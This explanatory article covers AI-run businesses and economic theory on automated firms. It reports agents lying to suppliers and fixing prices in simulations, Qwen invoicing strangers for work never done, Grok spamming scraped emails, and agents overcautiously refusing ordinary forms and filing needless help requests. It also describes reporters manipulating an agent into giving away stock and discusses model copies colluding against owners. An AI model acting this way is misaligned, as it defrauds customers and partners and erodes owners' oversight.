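# Cooperation among fully automated companies: how AI-run firms might trade, collude and be governed

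## What a fully automated company is and how far existing ones have got

A fully automated company is a firm in which AI agents make all operating and management decisions, from purchasing to long-term strategy. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, sending messages and spending money. No existing company meets this strict definition, but since 2025 AI developers and startups have put agents in charge of small shops, a café and several online businesses. The results give some idea of what a fully automated company could do and where it would still need people.

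Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, is one of the best-known cases. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real settings, signed a three-year lease on the premises, handed them to an agent named Luna and told it to turn a profit. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Luna chose the concept, set the prices, found the stock, hired the staff and commissioned a muralist. SFist (2026) reported that Luna could spend up to $100,000 on the startup's credit card, and that it had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule anyone to work there. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that attendants greet customers and restock shelves, while Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers.

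### Who does the work, who decides and who owns

People call a business "AI-run" for different reasons, which may concern who does the work, who makes the decisions or who owns the firm. A company is fully automated only if AI makes every management decision, regardless of who does the work or owns the firm. A shop with human staff could therefore qualify, but a factory full of robots under a human manager would not.

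Accounts differ on whether Luna runs its shop without human decisions. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company's shops have zero human "decision-makers". The founders told Good Morning America that they watched Luna hire and did not intervene, even when it offered someone a job three minutes into a call or turned down applicants with computer science backgrounds because they had never worked in retail. *On Running a Real Business*, a post from Andon Market under Luna's name, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, but also a "Board" that Luna turns to when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. This is the shop's own account, and the decisions that involve people could be the important ones.

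Luna made one such decision in August 2026, when it recommended dismissing an employee. People reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder.

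Ownership is the easiest of the three questions to get wrong. The AI Luna owns Andon Market in name only, because Andon Labs signed the lease and formally employs the two full-time workers. The shop still advertises itself as San Francisco's "first AI-owned boutique", and a motto on its website is signed "Luna, Owner".

In 2025, a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, began running Project Vend, a shop in the company's offices. AI models started fifteen online businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench, a test that Andon Labs ran at the end of November 2026. The startup Skyfall AI wants to buy an existing company and let its own AI run it.

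| Business | Who does the work | Who decides | Who owns or funds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | An AI agent handles orders and messages; people deliver and restock | The agent sets stock and prices; people check purchases | Anthropic, with Andon Labs |
| Andon Market | An AI agent deals with suppliers; two employees staff the shop | The agent, with a "Board" for hard cases and people to carry out a dismissal | Andon Labs |
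| Make Me a Million-Bench | AI agents do nearly everything | The agents, within rules that Andon Labs set | Andon Labs |
| Skyfall's plan | AI, with fewer people over time | AI, over pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations | Skyfall |
| A fully automated company | AI, people or both | AI agents alone | Anyone the law allows |

All the existing cases are AI-run businesses in a looser sense, in which AI makes the daily decisions but people may own the business, supervise it or do some of the tasks. The fifteen online businesses, which lasted a little over three days, come closest to the strict definition.

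### Some terms from economics and game theory

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A manager is the agent of the shareholders, and Luna is the agent of Andon Labs. Trouble arises when the agent's aims differ from the principal's, or when the agent knows things that the principal cannot check.

Dealing with other firms brings transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, bargaining, and writing and enforcing a contract. If a deal goes badly wrong, limited liability means the owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose a company with $10,000 of capital and no insurance causes $1 million of damage. Its owners lose $10,000, and the people it harmed bear nearly all of the damage.

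Firms can also collude, either explicitly or tacitly. In explicit collusion, rivals agree to raise prices or divide a market, and economists call such a group a cartel. In tacit collusion, each rival keeps its price above the competitive level without an agreement, because it expects the others to punish any undercutting.

Both kinds of collusion, and much honest trade, have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two shops might each choose between keeping a high price ("cooperate") and undercutting the other ("defect"). The first number in each cell is shop A's payoff, and the second is shop B's.

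| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. They end up with 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

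Repeating the game can change the answer. Suppose the shops meet every week with no fixed end, and each values next week's profit at a fraction δ of this week's. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to a shop. Defecting brings 5 once and then 1 a week, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is therefore at least as profitable as defecting if the shops care enough about future profit, which here means that δ is ½ or more. When a seller cooperates by shipping the goods and a buyer by paying for them, both gain and nobody is harmed, but when two shops cooperate by keeping their prices up, their customers pay more.

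### Project Vend

The first real shop of this kind was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent, nicknamed Claudius, choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but bad at making money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It bought tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and priced them below cost. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers.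 Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. At one point it also insisted that it was human and would make deliveries in a blue blazer.

Anthropic traced much of this to Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to grant customers' requests. This is an unusual principal-agent problem because Claudius enriched the customers at the owner's expense, rather than itself as a dishonest shop manager would.

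Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which brought newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, a change that Anthropic ranks among the most useful. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

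A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved lenient treatment of customers roughly eight times as often as it refused it, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which suggests that an AI agent may be a poor supervisor of another built on the same model. A third agent, which made custom merchandise, worked better, and Anthropic credits the clear separation of roles.

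Neither Claudius nor the chief executive could cope with people who tried to trick them. Staff nearly got them to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which a US law of 1958 forbids. Staff also persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had won an election for chief executive. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run the machine in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

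### A simulated year with a vending machine

A single shop is weak evidence, and nobody can rerun it with a different model. Andon Labs had already built a simulation that allows such comparisons. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine and found that their performance varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or went into a "meltdown" from which it seldom recovered.

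The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for wholesalers, bargains with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the vending machine and sets prices, while demand shifts with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model cannot pay this for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, normally averaged over five runs.

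| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $7,524 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | $35 |

These scores are as of September 2026. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its starting money, while Grok 4.7, a few versions later, multiplied its own twentyfold. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good but not necessarily optimal human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the best model's result.

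Newer models are not always better at this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document around a hundred times per run. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At its highest setting, the model reasoned at such length that the software had to condense its history more than twice as often, and may have lost details each time. The model did better with less reasoning, which fits this explanation. Petersson's result from the year before is some evidence against it, because breakdowns showed no clear link to the point at which a model's memory filled up.

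More skilful models have brought a different sort of problem. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 took the prices it had really paid, cut each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that these were what its previous distributor had charged. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose, so innocent slips do not explain the result. The incentives may explain some of it. The instructions tell the model that only its bank balance counts, and a simulated supplier cannot sue or warn the rest of the trade. (Andon Labs also runs a version with several competing machines, in which some models have fixed prices with their rivals.)

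It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real commerce, partly because the models often realise that they are in a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the extreme case. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recalled details of the benchmark's own paper, thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth.

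### Real customers

The results are much worse with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a live iPhone app with 61 users and $350 in funds. It had 24 hours, its own computer and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It made several sound changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It finished with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue.

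The company repeated the exercise with seven models, giving each $300 and three days, and again nobody bought anything. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had never done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. Almost every agent chose to spend most of its time inactive. The agents used about $2,800 in computing fees and only $360 in actual transactions.

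Andon Labs imposed stricter rules in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three of the newest models each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All fifteen businesses lost money.

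| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The ranking by profit makes cautious models look more successful than they were. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it hardly advertised, and it read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Fable 5.2 found real demand, mainly for building-permit reports and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. Faisal notes that the losses exclude computing costs.

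Many human founders would also be losing money after 77 hours, having paid for their advertising up front, and five businesses per model is a small sample, so these losses don't necessarily show that AI management failed. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the Vending-Bench 2 simulation but made eleven of the twelve real sales. A good score on Vending-Bench 2 is weak evidence that a model can find customers, because the benchmark supplies them.

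Longer trials in physical shops have not clearly gone better. According to a summary on Slashdot, a reporter who visited Andon Market in September 2026 found no customers and a business that was losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence of how much business the shop does, and the founders had said from the start that they didn't expect it to be lucrative. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, the managing agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

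Most of these businesses started from nothing, which is hard for anyone. The startup Skyfall AI plans to buy an existing business instead. In July 2026 it said it would pay up to $1 million for a small software or online retail business that already had paying customers. Its AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while human involvement gradually shrank. The target is to double revenue within six months (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). The founders' evidence that this could work comes largely from *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, a video game about managing a theme park. The plan would still test whether an AI can keep an established business running for months, whereas Bottleneck Labs gave its app a single day.

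### How able the agents are at other work

Running a company takes many skills that running a vending machine does not. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on some of these with real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. It includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well.

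That share has risen very quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 2.5% for the best agent when the index appeared in October 2025, and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 about eight months later. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is still far too low for a company that must accept whatever work comes in. A company that can choose its products is better placed, because it can limit itself to what its agents do well.

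Epoch AI, a research group, tried to automate its own work. Its staff gave models tasks from their jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% in the October 2026 round. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key finding. A human manager can catch such faults, but in a fully automated company another AI agent would have to, and the example of Claudius's chief executive suggests that it might not.

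### What people still do

People do a fair amount of the work in every one of these businesses, for different reasons. Better models would remove some of those reasons but not others.

The law accounts for part of it, because an AI agent is not a legal person and somebody else has to sign the lease and be the employer. The same obstacle arises in routine online tasks. During Make Me a Million-Bench, Fable 5.2 refused to invent a date of birth for a website's sign-up form, on the grounds that this would be a false statement about identity. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up date and carried on. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf, and filed 21 requests for human help in a test that was supposed to involve none. The models were able to fill in the forms but lacked a truthful answer or the authority to give one, and a more capable model would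 have the same problem.

The owners chose to keep some human involvement as a precaution. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so that a person would check every purchase, though no law required this. Andon Labs, by contrast, let Luna use a company credit card.

AI also lacks some of the abilities needed to run a shop. Software cannot carry boxes or make coffee, so for now a shop needs somebody who can. Lapses of judgement are harder to plan for, because they tend to be discovered only when a person happens to notice them. One employee knew about the onion law, and another pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard and that the $10 an hour it was offering was below California's minimum wage.

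Both the law and Luna's limited ability kept it from handling the dismissal at Andon Market alone. As the legal employer, Andon Labs had to end the contract itself, whatever Luna recommended. Luna also needed a reminder of its own policy after 17 late arrivals.

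## Why automated companies might trade with each other instead of merging

An automated company that needs its contracts reviewed can give the work to its own agents or pay another company to do it. If every company did everything itself, automated companies would have little to trade, and the most efficient one might absorb the rest. Economists have had a theory of this choice since 1937. It identifies the factors that affect whether AI will lead to a few giant firms or many small ones, but it does not predict which will happen.

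### Making or buying

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when markets could in principle coordinate everything. His answer was what economists now call transaction costs. A buyer has to negotiate each purchase separately, and often cannot say in advance exactly what it will need. An employer instead makes a single contract, under which the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits. But as a firm takes on more activities, especially scattered and dissimilar ones, each extra activity becomes harder to organise and managers make more mistakes. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

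*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a paper on legal services, puts the choice in a simple form. Suppose a company needs q units of some kind of work a year. Buying costs p per unit, which should include transaction costs as well as the supplier's price. Doing the work in-house costs c per unit, plus a fixed amount F each year to maintain the necessary knowledge and supervision. The company should do the work itself if

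F + cq < pq

When p is greater than c, this is equivalent to q > F/(p − c). Suppose a company has 300 contracts to review each year, and AI changes its costs in one of three ways.

| | F | c | p | Break-even volume | Total in-house | Total if bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $6,000 | $20 | $50 | 200 | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| AI halves in-house costs only | $3,000 | $10 | $50 | 75 | $6,000 | $15,000 |
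| AI halves every cost | $3,000 | $10 | $25 | 200 | $6,000 | $7,500 |
| AI halves in-house costs and cuts the cost of buying by 70% | $3,000 | $10 | $15 | 600 | $6,000 | $4,500 |

If AI halves every cost, the break-even volume stays at 200 and the company keeps reviewing its own contracts. If its own costs halve but the cost of buying falls by 70%, the company switches to an outside supplier. Whether AI leads companies to buy more from outside therefore depends on which cost falls further, and this may differ from one kind of work to another.

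Coase made the same point in a footnote about the telephone, which would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using markets more than it cut the cost of organising work within a firm. He also noted that a sales tax applies to purchases but not to the same work done in-house, so taxes can make firms larger regardless of technology.

### The case for giant firms

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for very large firms in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can, so the failures of today's shopkeeping agents aren't direct evidence against his argument. He gives a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

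He argues that a company with one outstanding AI engineer could run a million copies of it, limited only by computing power. Spreading the cost of training over all the copies means the company can afford to give each one very deep expertise. It could also copy whole teams that have worked well together. The copies would then pass what they learn back to a central AI, through summaries or through changes to the model's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A human chief executive sees filtered reports, but this central AI could absorb every customer conversation and every engineering decision. Patel imagines copies of Google's chief executive replacing its 30,000 middle managers, and thinks that spending $100 billion a year on computing power for the central one could be worthwhile. He asks why a firm that can create any worker it needs would pay another firm's mark-up.

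But an outside supplier could do all of this too. It could copy its best staff just as cheaply and spread the cost of training them over many customers. Patel compares automated firms with human ones, whereas Coase's test compares doing the work in-house with buying it from another automated firm. Copying is a reason to merge only if suppliers charge well above cost, which they may not be able to do if several compete. Merging knowledge is a better argument for size, because parts of one company can pool everything they learn, while separate companies would hesitate to share that data.

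Patel himself doubts that one firm would take over the economy, and his reason comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern imagines running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner would make millions of decisions and learn almost nothing about which were good. Real firms therefore rely on faster internal measures, such as the number of daily users. These can drift away from what the business needs, and profit and loss eventually correct them. Gwern's example from AI is a DeepMind project that trained agents to play a capture-the-flag video game. The agents learned quickly from points scored during play, but an agent can collect points and still lose. So the researchers also selected agents by whether they won, and replaced weak ones with altered versions of better ones.

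A company that had taken over the whole economy would have no rivals to lose customers to. Patel suggests that a giant firm might make its departments compete for capital and computing power. But if a department sells only to other departments, its profit depends on prices that headquarters sets, and those prices may themselves be wrong. A firm therefore has a reason to buy some things outside even when making them looks slightly cheaper, since it can use outside prices to check whether its internal figures are realistic.

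### Whether copies of one AI have conflicts of interest

Patel also claims that a firm staffed by copies would have no principal-agent problem, because every employee would work only for the firm's profit. This matters because much of the cost of running a large human firm comes from supervising people who have their own aims. If that cost disappeared, one of the main limits on a firm's size would disappear too.

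Copies of a model start with the same weights, but they don't share instructions, information or memories. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers typically train agents to pursue narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served. If a company rewards a purchasing agent for low costs and a sales agent for satisfied customers, the two will disagree about quality much as human departments do, even if they are copies of one model. Gwern adds that copies can be hard to train to work together, because each update also changes all of an agent's partners and can disrupt the signals they have learned to use. He also compares firms with bodies, in which trillions of cells with nearly the same DNA cooperate for decades, but a few still turn cancerous. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that agents with the same origin will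 have the same interests.

The copies might also agree on the wrong aim. Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what goal a trained agent is pursuing, so a million copies could be loyal to each other and not to the owner. Their errors would also be correlated. Some of the mistakes made by a thousand human buyers cancel out because they differ, but a thousand copies may all make the same mistake. In Project Vend, Claudius and its chief executive ran on the same underlying model, and their shared tendency to be too generous to customers was a bigger problem than any rivalry between them.

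Running a company with copies of one model would probably remove laziness and office politics, which would be a large saving. Copies may also cooperate because each can predict what the other will do, which is relevant to contracts between companies too. But copies also share mistakes, and this is a reason to trade. A company that buys legal advice from a firm running a different model gets a second opinion that another copy of its own model may be unable to give.

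### The case for many small firms

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) looks at the transaction costs of buying from other firms. These costs come from tasks that AI agents could do very cheaply, such as learning prices and checking that the other side keeps to a contract. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and keep dozens of negotiations open for months, because it uses computing power instead of staff time. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. The paper doesn't claim that the change will always go in the same direction, but cheaper contracting favours buying if nothing else changes.

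*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI for fields such as accounting, law and healthcare. Their customers have tended to buy a complete package because combining parts from separate suppliers cost more than the package's mark-up. If an agent can combine the parts, customers can buy the easy ones separately and pay a package seller only for the hard ones.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, try to identify when this would work on a large scale. They have an interest in the answer because they founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents. They argue that a shared technical standard reduces the number of connections suppliers need. If every supplier needs its own link with every other, ten suppliers need 45 links and a hundred need 4,950. If each connects to a shared standard instead, they need only ten and a hundred. The remaining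 cost is checking the work. Small firms keep their advantage if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it. They lose it if, for example, doubling the number of suppliers on a job triples the cost of checking because nobody can tell whose error spoiled the result.

Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to shrink most in fields where knowledge changes fast, since a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many customers. They think industries with heavy capital needs, stable knowledge or strong network effects may consolidate. They also accept that AI cuts the cost of coordinating work inside a firm, which would by itself favor larger firms.

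Present-day agents look weak at checking suppliers, as Claude Opus 4.8's payments to fraudulent wholesalers showed. An agent can write to a hundred suppliers for almost nothing, but that saves little if it can't tell which of them are honest. Shahidi and colleagues add that cheap messages may clog the market, as when employers receive more AI-written job applications than they can screen, and that sellers may hide their true prices to make comparison harder. They note that many economists expected the internet to make sellers' prices converge, but this largely did not happen.

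*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) also points out that a company may have to defend work it buys as its own action. If a supplier's contract review misses a ruinous clause, the company that signed the contract is still bound by it. Companies will therefore keep some work in-house even when buying it would be cheaper.

### How knowledge and control could move to the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) explains more precisely why AI might concentrate control. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning cannot work because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot. The paper models a headquarters and two local managers, each running a café, for example. Either headquarters or the local manager can own a café's premises and ovens. Everyone then decides how much effort to invest, such as in learning what the neighbourhood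 likes to eat, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Afterwards they divide the proceeds.

The division follows the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the three could join the business. In half of those orders, a manager joins before headquarters and is on her own. In a sixth, she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining third she joins last. Ownership matters except when all three are present. A manager who owns her ovens can earn something alone, so she has more reason to make an effort.

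Two numbers decide which arrangement is better. The first, λ, measures how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of her effort's value that she could obtain without headquarters. If she owns her café, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is proportional to 1/6 + α/2. If headquarters owns both cafés, it is λ/6. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

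λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns everything, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition holds when joint direction makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

The model then adds Hayek's idea of local knowledge. Suppose a café's ovens are useless without what its manager knows, and she cannot pass that knowledge on. If headquarters owned the ovens, it would gain nothing, because it couldn't use them without her, and she would lose her fallback, so local ownership always produces more in this case.

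AI weakens this result by making local knowledge transferable. AI can draw on a shop's records, learn from how skilled staff work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, the earlier condition applies again, and central ownership is better if λ is large enough.

The last step concerns processing power. If there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is better when

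λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 4.8 for central control to be worthwhile if headquarters can handle 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. More capable AI raises K, which makes central control worthwhile even where the gains from coordination are modest.

The algebra is sound, but the assumptions fit automated companies less well than cafés with human managers. The model assumes that managers need a reason to invest effort. If an AI manager works equally hard whatever it owns, the model gives little reason to prefer one owner to another, and the choice depends on other things, such as delays and mistakes. The model also lets the two managers cooperate only through headquarters, not through direct deals. That excludes the main alternative to a merger, a contract between two independent businesses. If AI makes such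 contracts cheap and reliable, the cafés could get many of the benefits of coordination without a common owner.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also argue that a headquarters reduces the number of connections, since each manager can deal with the centre instead of every other manager. Klein and Wieczorek use nearly the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. Both are right that a hub reduces the number of connections, but the hub could be a shared standard that no headquarters controls.

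Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that even an economy run entirely by AI would keep some decisions local. Signals take time to travel, which matters in fast trading and far more for a rover on Mars. Contracts between machines would still not cover every situation. Laws may also require human judgement in some places or limit how much data one company can pool. But they expect considerably more centralisation overall, and point to early signs in retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers chose what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third.

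Walmart is a mixed example, though. It took decisions away from its store managers, but it kept buying from independent manufacturers, and the technology that helped it centralise control also made trade with them easier by letting it share live sales data. More recent research, summarised in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), links investment in AI to growth in sales and employment, concentrated among larger firms. That fits the prediction, but all of these firms had human staff, and large firms may simply find it easier to pay for AI.

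### What economists do not know about firms made of agents

Most theories of why firms stop growing rely on human limitations. People communicate slowly, know things they can't put into words, and would often prefer not to work. Hadfield and Koh observe that none of this need be true of AI agents, so economists lose their usual explanation of why one firm doesn't do everything. A firm's agents could also produce data that improves them, so that the firm's costs keep falling as it grows. In a model that Koh developed with two colleagues, cheaper coordination shifts the economy quite suddenly, rather than gradually, from many specialised firms to a few that operate across very different industries. Hadfield and Koh add that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not always harm consumers.

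Researchers disagree about whether language models have stable preferences. It is also unclear which agents should work together, or who should make the final decision when people and AI make different kinds of errors. Human firms depend heavily on informal understandings to fill the gaps in contracts, and nobody knows how to build agents that reliably share such norms.

In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, learning agents cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with each other. If agents within one company need contracts, and perhaps some internal form of money, then a merged company would still have to do much of the bargaining and enforcement that it merged to avoid.

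### Competition when firms can be copied

Gwern asks why the best-run companies of fifty years ago have not taken over every industry. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies differ and the bad ones go bankrupt, but they can't reproduce, because a new division full of different people may be nothing like its parent. An automated company could come much closer to reproducing itself. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe "machine-tacit knowledge", which a model has learned but cannot explain. The model's owner can pass this knowledge on to another machine by copying the weights. Good methods would then spread much faster than people can be trained, and firms with worse methods would lose customers sooner.

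However, only part of a business is software. A copy of Luna would arrive without Andon Market's lease, staff or customers. There is also not much worth copying yet, given the losses in Make Me a Million-Bench. Selection favors whatever earns a profit, so if lying to suppliers is profitable, firms that lie will be copied more. Copying could even slow improvement in the long run, because an industry of identical firms lacks the variation that selection works on. One unexpected change could also ruin them all at once.

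If every company can rent equally capable AI workers, Patel expects a company's advantage to lie in its intellectual property and data. In his example, General Motors could create engineers as good as Tesla's, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving behind it. Chatterji and colleagues are less sure that secrets will last, since AI may work out what a rival is doing. Companies have often avoided outside suppliers for fear of giving away what they know. If rivals' AI will discover it anyway, doing the work in-house no longer protects the secret, and buying from suppliers becomes more attractive.

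Computing power is harder to copy than software or ideas. Shahidi and colleagues warn that a few large firms control the computing power, data and distribution needed to build leading models. Thousands of small automated companies could therefore trade freely while all depending on the same few suppliers. The number of firms in an economy would then be a poor measure of how widely power is spread.

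Copying also makes it easier to split a company up. *A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional account written as if from 2041, imagines the largest firms founding most of the new ones, because they have the best records of which management methods work. Regulators then break up the monopolies, with less loss of efficiency than in the human era. The smaller loss is plausible, because each half of a divided company could keep a complete copy of the management, which is impossible when the managers are people.

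### What the owners can still see

Patel expects automation to worsen the principal-agent problem between shareholders and managers, even if the problem disappears lower down in the company. The AI managers would know nearly everything about the business, while the shareholders would know no more than they do now, which he puts at "roughly nothing". Machine-tacit knowledge would widen the gap, because an AI manager might be unable to explain a good decision even if it tried.

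Owners can still judge by results. Gwern notes that shareholders already do this with chief executives, since no set of rules captures what good management is. But profits come late, and a reckless company can look profitable for years before its risks cause losses. Owners could also pay for a second AI, built on a different model, to audit the first.

A merger removes some of the evidence owners can use to check their AI managers. When two companies trade, each owner can compare the price with what other suppliers charge. After a merger, the same transfer is an entry in accounts that the AI managers keep. An owner who can't follow the managers' reasoning may therefore prefer a smaller company that buys from others, even at a somewhat higher cost. The price comparison is useful only if the suppliers' AI agents haven't coordinated their prices.

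## How automated companies find, identify and pay one another

Suppose an automated company has 300 contracts to review and $4,500 to spend on an outside supplier. Its agents have to find a supplier, check its identity, agree on terms, pay, take delivery and handle any problems. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published open standards for several of these steps. The payment standards are mostly designed for a person shopping through an AI assistant, so two automated companies would have to add a good deal to them.

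### Finding a supplier

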